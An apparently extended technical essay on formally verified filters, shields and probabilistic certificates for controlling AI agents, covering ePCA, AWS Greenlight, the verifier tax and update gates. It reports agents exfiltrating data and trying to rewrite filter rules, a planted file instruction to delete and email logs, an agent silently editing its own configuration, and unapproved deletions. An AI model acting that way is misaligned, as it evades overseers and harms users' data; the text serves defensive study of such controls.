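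Suppose the monitor rejects an infinite run σ. It must do so after some number of steps i, when it has read only the beginning σᵢ. Its decision depends only on what it has read, so it rejects every run that begins with σᵢ. The runs it accepts therefore form a safety property.

A monitor that can only block actions cannot enforce "every lift call is eventually answered", because the lift might still come after any finite wait. It also cannot exactly enforce "the output reveals nothing about the secret", because checking that requires comparing several runs and the monitor observes only one.

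Monitors also cannot enforce some safety properties. "The lift answers every call within 60 seconds" is a safety property, but switching off the lift after 59 seconds does not prevent the violation. A monitor must be able to block the step that causes the violation, and it cannot block the passage of time. It must also be able to recognise the violating step. "Never start a program that will run for ever" is a safety property of an agent's actions, but checking it exactly would require solving the halting problem.

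### Changing actions instead of stopping the run

In 2005 Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker analysed monitors that can also hold back an action or insert a new one. They called these monitors edit automata and showed that these automata can enforce some requirements that are not safety properties.

For example, the owners of a database may require a log entry for every change, without setting a deadline. This requirement is not a safety property, because a missing entry could always arrive later. An editing monitor can enforce it by holding each write until the agent sends the matching log entry and then releasing both, so a write without an entry is never carried out.

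Holding actions back works for requirements that an infinite run meets if and only if infinitely many of its initial segments meet them. The monitor releases the held actions each time the run so far meets the requirement. "The agent eventually stops asking for permissions" does not have this form. Every finite run meets it, because the asking stops when the run ends, so a run in which the agent keeps asking forever violates the requirement even though all its finite initial segments meet it.

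Holding an action back also causes practical problems. An agent can continue without the result of a log entry, but it may need the result of a database query to choose its next step. The state can change during the delay, so the monitor has to check C again when it releases a write.

### Filters that look ahead

A filter that checks only whether the next action makes H true can act too late. In the queue model, for example, it would let a write join the queue, and there would then be no later action it could block.

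A run-time filter should refuse any action that might lead to a losing state of the safety game. For a finite system, the filter can be a table that lists the permitted actions in each state. Many papers call such a filter a shield. Other shields accept some risk but limit the probability of a violation.

In 2018, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues described two positions for a shield around a learning agent. The shield can come before the agent and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or come after the agent and replace any unsafe choice. For the file-permission agent, a shield before the agent would hide the write tool until C is true. This keeps the agent from making requests that will fail, but C may change between the listing and the write, so the system must still check C when the write takes effect.

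### A verified backup controller

Rejecting unsafe commands is not enough for a car, because it keeps moving while the filter rejects them. The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, adds a backup controller simple enough for engineers to verify. A complex, unverified controller normally controls the car, and a decision module switches to the backup when necessary. The proof covers the backup and the decision module.

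The decision module must switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe. The car in the earlier braking example can brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s², and its decision module runs every half second. At 20 m/s, the module has to switch if the car is within 54.4 m of the obstacle, the earlier figure for a half-second delay with acceleration. Switching at the stopping distance of 40 m would be too late. If the car is 41 m away at one check, the complex controller stays in control, and by the next check the car may be 30.75 m away and moving at 21 m/s. Even if the backup then brakes fully, the car hits the obstacle at 11.6 m/s, or 42 km/h.

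The complex controller can also weaken the backup. If its driving has overheated the brakes so that they deliver only 4 m/s², a switch at 54.4 m can lead to a collision at 9.4 m/s, or 34 km/h. The designer has to either assume weaker brakes, which here means switching at 65.4 m, or prevent the complex controller from overheating them.

SanDRA follows the same design by preparing its fail-safe plan in parallel with the language model's suggestions. For a software agent, a natural fallback is to restore the data from a copy. That would have failed in the PocketOS deletion, where a single call removed both the production database and its backups. The specification for such an agent should therefore also classify any state with no intact copy as unacceptable.

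### Proof-Constrained Action

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, built a filter for language-model agents around an SMT solver. They call the framework executable Proof-Constrained Action (ePCA). It handles each request as follows:

1. The agent submits an action in a fixed format, with a name and parameters. A parser rejects anything else.
2. A fixed table translates the request into a formula, j, without using a language model.
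3. The solver Z3 combines j with the current state, s, and the safety rules, Φ, and looks for values that satisfy s ∧ j ∧ Φ.
4. If it finds some, the action goes ahead. If there are none, the system blocks the action and the state stays as it was.

ePCA's name refers to proof-carrying code, George Necula's 1997 proposal that the supplier of a program should attach a proof that the program is safe. ePCA does not rely on any proof from the agent. It reads the parameters directly from the requested action, so the agent cannot offer a proof about one action and perform another.

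The trusted base consists of the parser, the translation table, the solver, the rules, the record of the state and the barrier that forces every action through them. Wu and colleagues treat the language model as an adversary that knows the rules and the checking method. They exclude physical attacks on the trusted base and leaks through side channels such as timing. Their safety theorem treats the rules as an inductive invariant and assumes that each action does exactly what its formula describes. That assumption is plausible for a bank transfer with two parameters but much harder to justify for a shell command.

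A satisfiable formula also shows only that an action could be safe. Suppose the rule is "write only if C". The file-permission agent has W true and requests a write, but the filter has no value for C because the confirmation service is down. The solver can satisfy the formula by setting C to true, so the write goes ahead even though C may be false. A safer check searches for values that satisfy s ∧ j ∧ ¬Φ, and so break the rules, and allows the action only if there are none. The two checks agree when the state and the request fix every value, as they do in Wu and colleagues' examples. Those examples also have no uncontrollable events, so checking the next state is enough, though it would not be for the database with a queue.

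In the first test scenario, an agent can transfer at most 500 a day in total. One attack splits a large payment into smaller ones. For example, three transfers of 200 are each under the limit, but the third would bring the total to 600, so the solver blocks it. The other attack is an attempt to change the limit, which requires privilege level 10, while the agent has level 1.

Wu and colleagues compared ePCA with a check that considers each request separately and with a language model acting as a judge. These are the shares of attacks that each defence blocked:

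| Model proposing the actions | Separate checks | Language-model judge | ePCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 83% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50% | 53% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 98% | 75% | 100% |
| Kimi k2.5 | 50% | 43% | 100% |

The paper labels these figures as accuracy, but they are consistent with its other scores only if they are the percentage of attacks blocked. ePCA also allowed every legitimate sequence of transfers. A sixth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced no valid runs.

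The attack success rate was zero because both attacks break rules that the researchers had written down, and a working solver has to block such attacks. An attack that the rules did not anticipate would have been a harder test. Wu and colleagues describe the experiments as illustrations of the mechanism, not as statistically representative benchmarks.

On average, the solver alone took 0.44 milliseconds, while the judge took 15.2 seconds to write its whole answer. The separate checks took about a microsecond.

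In the second scenario, a single run of 12 rounds, Kimi k2.5 tried to send confidential data from an internal network to the internet. The filter blocked it from contacting the internet from inside, so the agent switched to the public network. It could not read the confidential database from there, so it switched back and read the data. The filter then marked the session as tainted, and a rule barred any tainted session from the public network. The agent looked for other ways out and tried to change the rules, but the filter blocked each request. The agent described its position as a "catch-22" and stopped trying.

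The taint is a memory fact like H, but it belongs to the session, not the data. If the agent could also copy the data into an ordinary internal file, a later untainted session might read that file and send the data out. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the proof covers only the rules people have written, and recommend the method for a short list of non-negotiable limits.

### Does undecidability make violations certain?

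Wu and colleagues also argue that the behaviour of a language model is undecidable, so an unfiltered model under attack must be able to reach a forbidden state. As with the argument about containing a superintelligence, this does not follow, because a theorem about all programs does not rule out a proof that a particular one is safe. For example, a network whose weights make it always output "halt" never makes H true. A real language model also has fixed weights and a maximum input length, so questions about its next output are decidable in principle.

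There are better reasons to expect violations without a filter. An attacker who can make the model choose any action can make H true with "grant" followed by "write", as the table of six reachable states shows. Even without an attacker, a model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every token a nonzero probability, so it can produce any action its interface accepts and reach the unacceptable state, though perhaps with a tiny probability.

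The filter works only if the question it checks is decidable, which is one reason the format is fixed and the set of actions is small. A blocked action is an ordinary contradiction, such as a total that is both above 500 and at most 500, although Wu and colleagues liken it to a logical paradox.

### AWS Greenlight

AWS released Greenlight, its service for controlling AI agents, as a preview in December 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), Greenlight denies access to all tools and network destinations by default, and the customer chooses which to allow. A language model drafts rules from material that the customer selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Automated reasoning then checks for conflicting rules and for ways the agent could reach resources outside its approved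 access. Before accepting a change, the customer can see which recorded calls it would block.

This preview of blocked calls helps catch rules that are too strict. It is less useful for finding rules that are too weak, because the logs may not contain the dangerous call. Greenlight can also infer rules from an agent's past behaviour, but if the agent has always written without confirmation, that behaviour provides no basis for a rule requiring it.

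Greenlight enforces approved rules in AgentCore Gateway, which checks an agent's tool calls, or in Strands Box, an open-source sandbox. Both are outside the agent, so it cannot edit the rules. The default ban on network destinations also limits what an agent can do with an overly powerful access token, like the one in the PocketOS deletion. If the sandbox blocks the provider's address, the agent cannot use the token to bypass the gateway.

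Individual rules can still leave gaps. When Amazon introduced policies for AgentCore in December 2025, its example was a rule that blocks refunds above $1,000. As worded, the rule permits two $900 refunds to the same customer. Limiting the total requires tracking earlier refunds, as in Wu and colleagues' first scenario.

Amazon's claims for Greenlight vary in strength. Amazon's *2026 AWS re:Invent News Brief* (2026) describes the service as "mathematically proving [agents] keep within bounds". TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'* quotes an AWS post saying that agents using Greenlight "can be trusted with even high-stakes tasks".

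In an interview for Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, Shawn Bice of AWS said that Greenlight's proof applies only to the rules and the system that a customer has specified and modelled. He called Greenlight one tool among several and said there is no miracle solution for AI safety. He declined to estimate how long it takes to turn a company's policies into rules, because legal, financial and other teams may have conflicting requirements. Greenlight can find these conflicts, but people have to resolve them.

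Bice's example of a rule was that an airline's agent must never leave a passenger stranded. A filter cannot enforce this directly, because bad weather may cancel the only flight. It can enforce a narrower rule, such as "do not cancel a booking until the passenger has a confirmed replacement". The proof would then cover cancellations by the agent, and the airline would have to decide whether that is close enough to what it wants.

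Solvers can also check changes to the rules. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026), a research note from NVIDIA, applies them to changes in the permissions of long-running agents. One kind of query tests containment, meaning that a new policy allows nothing beyond an existing limit. A solver can test this the way Zelkova tests for public access, by looking for a request that the new policy allows and the limit forbids.

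### The verifier tax

An agent that is prevented from breaking safety rules can still fail to complete its work. Dantas and colleagues measure safety and task completion together with the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a safety rule.

A filter that stops the run at the first violation cannot raise the safe success rate. Suppose an agent completes 90 of 100 tasks correctly, 40 of them without a violation. The filter lets those 40 runs finish and stops the other 50. The safe success rate is 40 per cent with or without the filter, and false alarms would lower it. The rate rises only if the agent can continue after the filter refuses an action and finds a safe way to finish the task.

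The same limit applies to an argument for Greenlight. ITWeb reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said an error rate of 0.1 per cent leaves about a 35 per cent chance of completing 1,000 loops successfully. If the errors are independent, the figure is 37 per cent. A filter can stop some of those errors from breaking a rule, but the agent still has to find the right action after being blocked.

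Dantas and colleagues use the term "verifier tax" for the drop in completed tasks when unsafe actions are blocked. Their evidence is the study in which blocking 94 per cent of unsafe actions left fewer than 5 per cent of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings. The study used τ-Bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow a written policy while it changes orders or bookings through software tools. The benchmark compares the final database with the correct one.

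A filter that blocks 94 per cent of unsafe actions is also much weaker than a verified one. If an agent makes 10 unsafe attempts in a task and the filter has an independent 94 per cent chance of catching each one, the chance that it catches them all is 54 per cent. With 50 attempts, the chance is 4.5 per cent. This is only an illustration, but an agent that keeps trying other routes can get past a filter that blocks most single unsafe actions. A verified filter would prevent the violations it covers, but the agent might still finish few tasks.

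The size of the verifier tax is uncertain. Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026 and reviewed 38 studies. They rated the τ-Bench study at moderate risk of bias, and its finding still needs independent replication. Using GRADE, a standard scale for confidence in evidence, they gave seven of their nine main claims the lowest rating, "Very Low", which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. They also report that run-time monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65 per cent in one study of household agents, and that the guarantees from such monitoring cover only single steps or short sequences.

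### Choosing what to do after a refusal

The designer can influence how many tasks the agent finishes by choosing what happens after a refusal. Suppose the file-permission agent proposes a write when W is true and C is false.

| Response | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | The run ends and production is unchanged | The task is unfinished, and stopping halfway through a change can do harm |
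| Replace | The filter sends "ask" in place of "write" | The agent may continue as if the write had happened, unless the filter reports the replacement |
| Ask again | The filter returns the rule that blocked the write, and the agent proposes another action | The agent may repeat the request or search for a gap in the rules |

H stays false in all three cases. Asking again gives the agent the most freedom to find a safe route, and naming the broken rule helps guide its search. ePCA can name the rule because its solver tracks which rules caused the contradiction.

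Repeated attempts do no harm if the rules cover every unacceptable state, since the filter checks every proposal the same way. If the rules have a gap, each attempt is another chance to find it. Kimi k2.5 kept trying for several rounds after the taint had blocked its way out. A designer can have the system pass the task to a person after a set number of refusals. That person will see far fewer requests than someone who has to approve every action.

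## Bounding the probability of reaching an unacceptable state

The filters described so far either block an action or allow it, but an allowed action can still carry risk. For example, a human may withdraw a confirmation too late to stop a write. If every useful action carries some risk, an engineer can only limit the probability that a run ever reaches an unacceptable state.

### Why a low error rate per step can mislead

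The earlier figure of 37 per cent for 1,000 loops with a 0.1 per cent error rate assumes that errors are independent. Without independence, the share of clean runs could be anywhere from zero, if every run contains exactly one error, to 99.9 per cent, if all the errors fall in one run out of every thousand. Whether or not errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the chances in each loop, which is known as the union bound. Here that sum is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, so the bound rules nothing out.

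An exact formula uses the hazard λₜ, the probability that a run fails at step t if it has not failed before:

Pr(no failure in T steps) = (1 − λ₁) · (1 − λ₂) · … · (1 − λ_T)

If the hazard is constant, the probability of avoiding an unacceptable state falls exponentially with time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant hazard fitted the results of several older agents on software and research tasks about as well as a more complicated curve, but called the evidence only suggestive. An agent with a constant hazard has a half-life, so if it completes half of its one-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of its two-hour tasks and reaches 99 per cent only on tasks of less than a minute.

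More recent results on a different benchmark do not fit the assumption that errors are independent. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 language models chains of up to 20 linked tasks that required calls to software services. If errors were independent, the success rates on single tasks would imply that 41.4 per cent of the 20-task chains succeed, but 74.4 per cent did. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which skips some intermediate steps. A model that handles the early tasks in a chain also tends to handle the later ones.

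Dependence between errors can also make long runs worse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a GPT-4 coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5 per cent of the time, but only 57.2 per cent after a failed edit. GPT-4 is an old model, so the pattern matters more than the figures. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) concludes that assuming errors are independent is useful as a baseline, but that independence is not a confirmed law.

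The hazard λₜ is hard to measure at late steps because, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, only runs that survive to step t provide data about it. With a constant hazard of 1 per cent per step, about 66 of 10,000 runs would survive 500 steps.

### Value iteration against the worst controller

Measured hazards also belong to one language model. A bound that covers every model has to assume the worst choice of actions. Let Vₖ(s) be the highest probability, over all ways of choosing permitted actions, of reaching an unacceptable state within k steps from state s. V₀(s) is 1 if s is unacceptable and 0 otherwise. For an acceptable state,

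Vₖ(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₖ₋₁(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over every possible next state s′. The value of an unacceptable state stays at 1. Engineers call this calculation value iteration. It resembles the backward search in a safety game, with probabilities in place of "losing" and "not losing".

Suppose the file-permission agent already has write permission, and its filter blocks "write" while C is false. Each "ask" gets a confirmation with probability 0.5, and each confirmation covers one write. In 1 per cent of writes, the human withdraws confirmation too late for the filter to react, and H becomes true.

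| Steps left | Highest risk if C is false | Highest risk if C is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.75% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 1.12% | 1.74% |

With two steps left and C false, the worst controller asks and then writes if it gets a yes, so the risk is 0.5 × 1% = 0.5%. With three steps left and C true, it writes at once. If no harm results, it has two steps left with C false, so the total risk is 1% + 0.99 × 0.5%, or about 1.5%. A controller that uses the whole transcript or picks actions at random can't exceed this risk, because an average over the permitted actions never exceeds the maximum.

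### Baheri and Wei's assumptions

Nobody knows the true probabilities for a real system. Baheri and Wei estimate them from an agent's logs and compute a bound that allows for errors in the estimates. The states consist of yes-or-no facts, as in the file-permission example, and the actions are types of tool call. A type can include a safety-relevant detail, such as whether a file is in a protected directory. The filter lists the permitted types in each state and always permits "halt". The method makes four assumptions:

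| Assumption | Meaning | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Markov property | Given the facts and the action, the rest of the transcript does not help to predict the next state | A human who has refused twice is less likely to agree the third time |
| Irreversibility | An unacceptable state lasts for ever | The model leaves out a memory fact such as H, so the record of the harm disappears |
| Safe stop | "Halt" always leads to a safe state | Stopping halfway through a change corrupts the data |
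| Controller independence | The tools respond the same way whichever model calls them | A human agrees more readily when one model asks than when another does |

### Computing the margin of error

Each combination of a state and an action is a row in the table of probabilities. For each row, Baheri and Wei count how often each next state followed, and allow for a margin of error of

β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2ᵏ − 2) · R / δ ) )

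where n is the number of samples for the row, k is the number of possible next states, R is the number of rows and δ is the accepted chance that at least one row lies outside its margin. The margin, or confidence radius, limits the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated probabilities in the row.

With two possible next states, 96 rows, δ = 0.05 and 4,000 samples per row, the logarithm is ln(3,840) ≈ 8.25, so β = √(0.0005 × 8.25) ≈ 0.064. Quadrupling the samples halves β to 0.032. Any probability added to one outcome must come from the other, so a radius of β = 0.064 allows at most 0.032 of probability to move between them.

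Earlier results affect which actions an agent tries next, so its logs are not a random sample. Baheri and Wei therefore fix n for each row before looking at the data and use only the first n samples. If a row has fewer than n samples, they allow any probabilities over its possible next states, which loosens the bound but keeps it valid.

Value iteration then also takes the worst case over the probabilities:

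Vₖ(s) = maxₐ max_q Σ q(s′) · Vₖ₋₁(s′)

Here q is any set of probabilities within the row's margin. To find the worst q, the program shifts at most β/2 of the probability from the safest next states to the most dangerous ones. *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2020) showed that this kind of calculation takes little more time than ordinary value iteration.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes the calculation as a game in which the agent's opponent, "nature", picks the probabilities. Baheri and Wei let nature pick each row separately. If one faulty network connection affects several rows, some of the combinations nature can pick may be impossible, so the bound still holds but may be higher than necessary.

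Suppose the logs for the small example give estimates of 50 per cent for a confirmation and 1 per cent for a late withdrawal. With a radius of 0.064, the calculation must use 53.2 and 4.2 per cent instead, which raises the calculated four-step risk, starting with C false, from 1.1 to 4.9 per cent. With four times as much data, the calculated risk is 3.0 per cent.

### Why the bound covers every controller

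With 95 per cent confidence, every true row lies within its margin. The true probabilities are then among those the robust calculation allows, so the robust value is at least as high as the true risk with one step left and, by induction, with any number of steps left. The only assumption about the language model is that the filter limits its actions. An operator can therefore replace the model without repeating the calculation, as long as the environment, the interface, the permissions, the chosen facts and the definition of harm stay the same.

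*ProbGuard* (2025) instead learns the probabilities of moving between states under one particular agent. This can give a lower estimate of the risk for a careful agent, but the method has to relearn the probabilities when the model changes. The review by Dantas and colleagues found no other study that addressed probabilistic safety.

### Choosing which actions to forbid

Baheri and Wei's program starts by permitting every action. It then forbids one action in one state at a time, preferring removals that reduce the risk a lot and hinder the task little, until the bound is within the risk budget. If nothing else works, it ends with a filter that permits only "halt".

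Limiting the risk of each action does not ensure that the total risk stays low. If a filter permits any action with up to a 1 per cent chance of harm, 50 such actions can add up to a risk of 39 per cent.

A filter also cannot guarantee a probabilistic limit without restricting some agents that already meet it, as Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. In their example, chance sends the agent to one of two equally likely states, each with a safe action and an action certain to cause harm. The limit is a 50 per cent risk of harm. An agent that would take the harmful action in only one state meets the limit, but an agent that would take it in both does not. In any one run, the filter has no information about what the agent would have done in the other state. To guarantee the limit, it must therefore forbid the harmful action in at least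 one state, even for agents that were within the limit.

### Tests with known and unknown risks

Baheri and Wei first tested their method on a 7-by-7 grid with a forbidden block in the middle, where they knew the true probabilities. Moves went wrong 16 per cent of the time, each run lasted 16 steps and the risk budget was 10 per cent. They drew 100 sets of logs at each of two sizes and built a filter from each set.

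| Logged runs per set | Average certified risk | Average true worst-case risk | Sets with true risk within the certificate and the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 7.6% | 0.2% | 100 of 100 |
| 12,000 | 7.4% | 0.8% | 100 of 100 |

With more data, the filters could meet the budget while forbidding fewer actions, so the true risk rose. The certificates were very conservative. One filter built from 12,000 runs forbade about half of the available combinations of state and action. Baheri and Wei calculate that using the discarded samples would have cut this to about a quarter.

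Baheri and Wei also built a small file system in which an agent has to get confirmation before it changes production. One route to harm is to take write permission too early and then write or delete. Another is to delete files elsewhere and then send a message. They built five filters from the logs of 4,000 runs of a careful scripted agent that never took either route, and tested each filter against an adversary.

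| Filter | Certified risk | Risk with an adversary | State-action pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in: treats the estimates as exact | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Covers only the agent in the logs | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Forbids anything seen fewer than 10 times | None | 0 | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0 | 0 | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei's method | 0 | 0 | 4.2% |

The plug-in filter assigned the unseen hazards zero probability, so it left both routes open. When an action had too few samples, Baheri and Wei's filter considered every possible outcome and blocked the action if any of them could lead to harm.

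They then put seven controllers behind this filter without rebuilding it: the scripted agent, and Qwen2.5 language models of three sizes at two temperature settings, which control how random their choices are. Each controller ran 150 times. In 39 of the 150 runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. These are the results for the scripted agent and the three models at temperature 0:

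| Controller | Unsafe runs without the filter | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 78.7% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 20.7% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

With the filter, none of the 1,050 runs was unsafe. The 3-billion-parameter model tended to take write permission before getting confirmation. It succeeded far more often because, when the filter blocked this and asked for another action, it went back for the confirmation. The smallest model kept proposing the forbidden action until the system halted the run.

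### What zero failures can prove

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives an upper bound on p with 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 150 runs the bound is 2 per cent, and for 1,050 it is 0.29 per cent. The lower bound applies to the average failure rate across the seven controllers, so one of them could have a higher rate. It also applies only to the tested mixture of ordinary and attacked runs. For one controller's 39 attacked runs, the bound is 7.4 per cent. Showing by testing alone that a failure rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure.

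The count n has to be the number of independent cases. Wan and colleagues had some tasks that none of their 19 models passed. Treating the models as independent (n = 19) puts an upper bound of 14.6 per cent on the chance that a model passes such a task. But the models came from only about seven separate training pipelines, and with n = 7 the bound is 34.8 per cent. Six of Baheri and Wei's seven controllers came from a single model family, so their 1,050 runs are weak evidence that the filter works for unrelated models. That claim rests on the theorem and its assumptions.

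### Where the certificate could fail

The guarantee holds only if the designer lists every possible result of each action. Including impossible results loosens the bound but doesn't break the guarantee. Before the PocketOS deletion, for example, an engineer might have left the loss of the backups off the list, and no amount of data about other calls would have corrected the mistake.

In the file-system test, the certified risk was zero to two decimal places, which suggests that the filter had blocked every known route to harm. The list of possible results probably mattered more there than the estimated probabilities. The grid is a better test of the statistics, but the certified risk there was about 9 to 38 times the true risk.

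The margin is especially loose for rare harms. Suppose an action has never caused harm in the logs. With 96 rows and two outcomes, the formula needs about 4.1 million samples of that action to bound its risk at 0.1 per cent. The bound for zero observed failures, with the same allowance for 96 rows, needs about 7,600. If the method used such bounds, it could certify useful but slightly risky actions with much less data.

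Baheri and Wei tested the Markov property by checking whether the previous state helped predict the next one. It did not help in any of the 160 grid rows or 15 file-system rows with enough data. When they removed the fact recording confirmation, the test detected a problem in 4 of 7 rows. The test covers only rows that appear in the logs, and it can miss dependence on events further back. When they also took the previous action into account, no grid row had enough data to test.

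Even a small dependence on history can loosen the bound considerably. If the history can shift the probabilities in a row by up to η, the bound on a run of T steps can rise by up to Tη/2. The largest difference between histories in the file-system test was 0.08, which was within the range expected from chance. If that difference were real, the bound on a 10-step run could rise by 40 percentage points, when the risk budget was 5. Limiting the rise to 1 percentage point would require η to be at most 0.002, far smaller than this test could detect.

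Baheri and Wei also built the file system themselves, so they could choose facts that fitted it. The language models were small and dated from 2024. The theorem does not depend on a model's size, but a stronger model may find actions that the list of types describes badly. For instance, two messages of the same type can have very different effects on the reader.

The budget also applies to only one task of limited length. If each task independently carries the full permitted risk of 5 per cent, the chance of at least one harmful outcome in 100 tasks is 99.4 per cent. An operator has to set the budget for the whole deployment and divide it among the tasks.

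### Three layers of probabilistic contracts

Bensalem and colleagues propose contracts that hold with stated probabilities, arranged in three layers, with each layer's guarantee serving as the next layer's assumption. Their example is a care-home robot that must visit three rooms, bring water if residents need it and avoid disturbing anyone during rest periods. The user layer checks the plan against the instructions and rules before the robot looks at its surroundings. The operational layer uses sensor data to decide whether the robot may act in current conditions, and might block a visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way. The functional layer controls speed and force while the robot moves.

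Bensalem and colleagues argue that a safe agent needs all three layers because the necessary information arrives at different times. For example, no check of the plan can show that a corridor will be clear an hour later. This is a good argument for checking at several moments, but it does not show that three separate components are needed. They count a single component that makes the checks in sequence as three layers with hidden boundaries, so their claim that three layers are necessary is partly true by definition. They prefer visible boundaries because auditors can then test each layer separately.

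Engineers can combine the layers' guarantees, but the result depends on what they know about how failures overlap. Bensalem and colleagues use illustrative success rates of 95, 90 and 92 per cent.

| Information used | Calculation | Probability that all three succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rates only | 1 − (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.08) | At least 77% |
| Separate rates, assuming independence | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 | 78.7% |
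| How often layers fail together | Add and subtract the overlaps | 82.6% |
| Each layer's rate when the earlier layers succeed | 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 | 85.7% |

The top row is the union bound again, and it needs no independence. The bottom two rows use exact formulas, so they should agree, but their illustrative inputs contradict each other. If each pair of layers fails together in 2 per cent of cases and all three in 0.4 per cent, the later rates in the bottom row must be about 91.6 and 94.9 per cent, and both rows then give 82.6 per cent. The 83.0 per cent that the paper gives as a lower bound is an upper bound, because the calculation adds the overlaps between pairs without subtracting the cases where all three layers fail.

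Because such rates are hard to estimate for a language-model agent, Bensalem and colleagues describe their formulas only as a target for certification. Combining estimates also lowers the statistical confidence. If each of three rates has a 95 per cent confidence bound, engineers can guarantee only 85 per cent confidence that all three bounds are right.

An engineer could use Baheri and Wei's certificate for one part of such a design. Suppose a check on the user's intent fails on at most 5 per cent of tasks, and the filter limits the risk of irreversible harm to 5 per cent. By the union bound, at most 10 per cent of tasks have either problem. An engineer who switched to a new language model would need to remeasure only the first figure.

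## Keeping a proof valid when the system changes itself

An operator can replace the language model behind Baheri and Wei's filter without invalidating the certificate, as long as the tools, permissions and chosen facts stay the same. But many updates change those too, and some agents can now make such updates without approval.

### What an update can break

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the typical form of a verification result as "if the environment satisfies φ, the behaviour satisfies ψ". An update to the system can invalidate the proof that φ implies ψ, make φ false, or change what ψ means.

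| What changes | Example with the file-permission agent | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A new release of the filter no longer checks C | "Write" can make H true |
| Action set | The vendor adds "restore", which overwrites production from a backup | The proof never considered this action |
| Environment | Confirmations can now expire | W → C may stop being true |
| Meaning of a fact | A script now answers routine requests, so C no longer means that a human agreed | H stays false after changes that no human approved |

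Rerunning the proof catches changes to the code, the actions or the environment if someone has updated the model, but not changes in what the formulas and transitions mean, because they look the same as before.

Some updates never go through a release process. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a report of an OpenClaw agent that scheduled a nightly job to add instructions to its own configuration file. Nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Another agent began deleting a user's emails after the software that shortens its transcript dropped an instruction to ask first.

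### Induction over versions

A proof can cover a whole series of versions if every update meets conditions that carry the guarantee forward. Each version needs an invariant and a gate, the component that decides whether to accept the next update. The gate may accept a new version only if:

- every state in which the switch can happen satisfies the new invariant
- every step of the new version preserves that invariant, which excludes all unacceptable states
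- the new version's gate applies these same conditions to the update after it.

If the original version is safe and its gate works, every later version is safe too. Without the condition on the gate, the argument covers only one update, because version 2 might keep H false but contain a gate that accepts everything, and version 3 could then do anything.

The condition on the switch is also easy to miss. Two designs for the file-permission agent keep H false from the starting state. One allows "grant" only when C is true, and the other uses a filter to block "write" whenever W is true and C is false. Suppose the agent takes write permission without asking while running with the filter, and its operator then switches it to the restricted "grant". W is already true, C is false, and the filter is gone, so the next write makes H true.

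Both designs had correct proofs, but the restricted design's invariant includes W → C, which was false when the system switched to that design. The operator can avoid this by making W false during the switch. Switching in the other direction is always safe because the filter's invariant is only "H is false".

### Finite risk and endless progress

A gate that relies on tests or statistics can make a mistake at any update. With a constant risk of 0.001 per update, the expected number of failures in 1,000 updates is one. If the risk starts at 0.001 and halves with each update, the total risk is 0.001 + 0.0005 + 0.00025 + …, which never exceeds 0.002.

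Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a system can keep its total risk finite and still improve for ever. For the nth proposal, let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts it if it is unsafe, and TPRₙ (the true positive rate) the probability that the gate accepts it if it is safe. The two conditions are

Σ δₙ < ∞ and Σ TPRₙ = ∞

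A statistical gate reduces each proposal to a few features and classifies it. If safe and unsafe proposals can have the same features, a stricter gate also rejects more of the safe ones. Suppose the features follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres Δ standard deviations apart. The best possible gate then has

TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With Δ = 1, a gate with δ = 0.001 accepts 1.8 per cent of safe proposals.

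| Risk if the proposal is unsafe | Total risk | Expected number of safe updates accepted, if all proposals are safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 every time | Grows without limit | 18 per 1,000 proposals, for ever |
| 0.001, halving each time | 0.002 | 0.045 in total |

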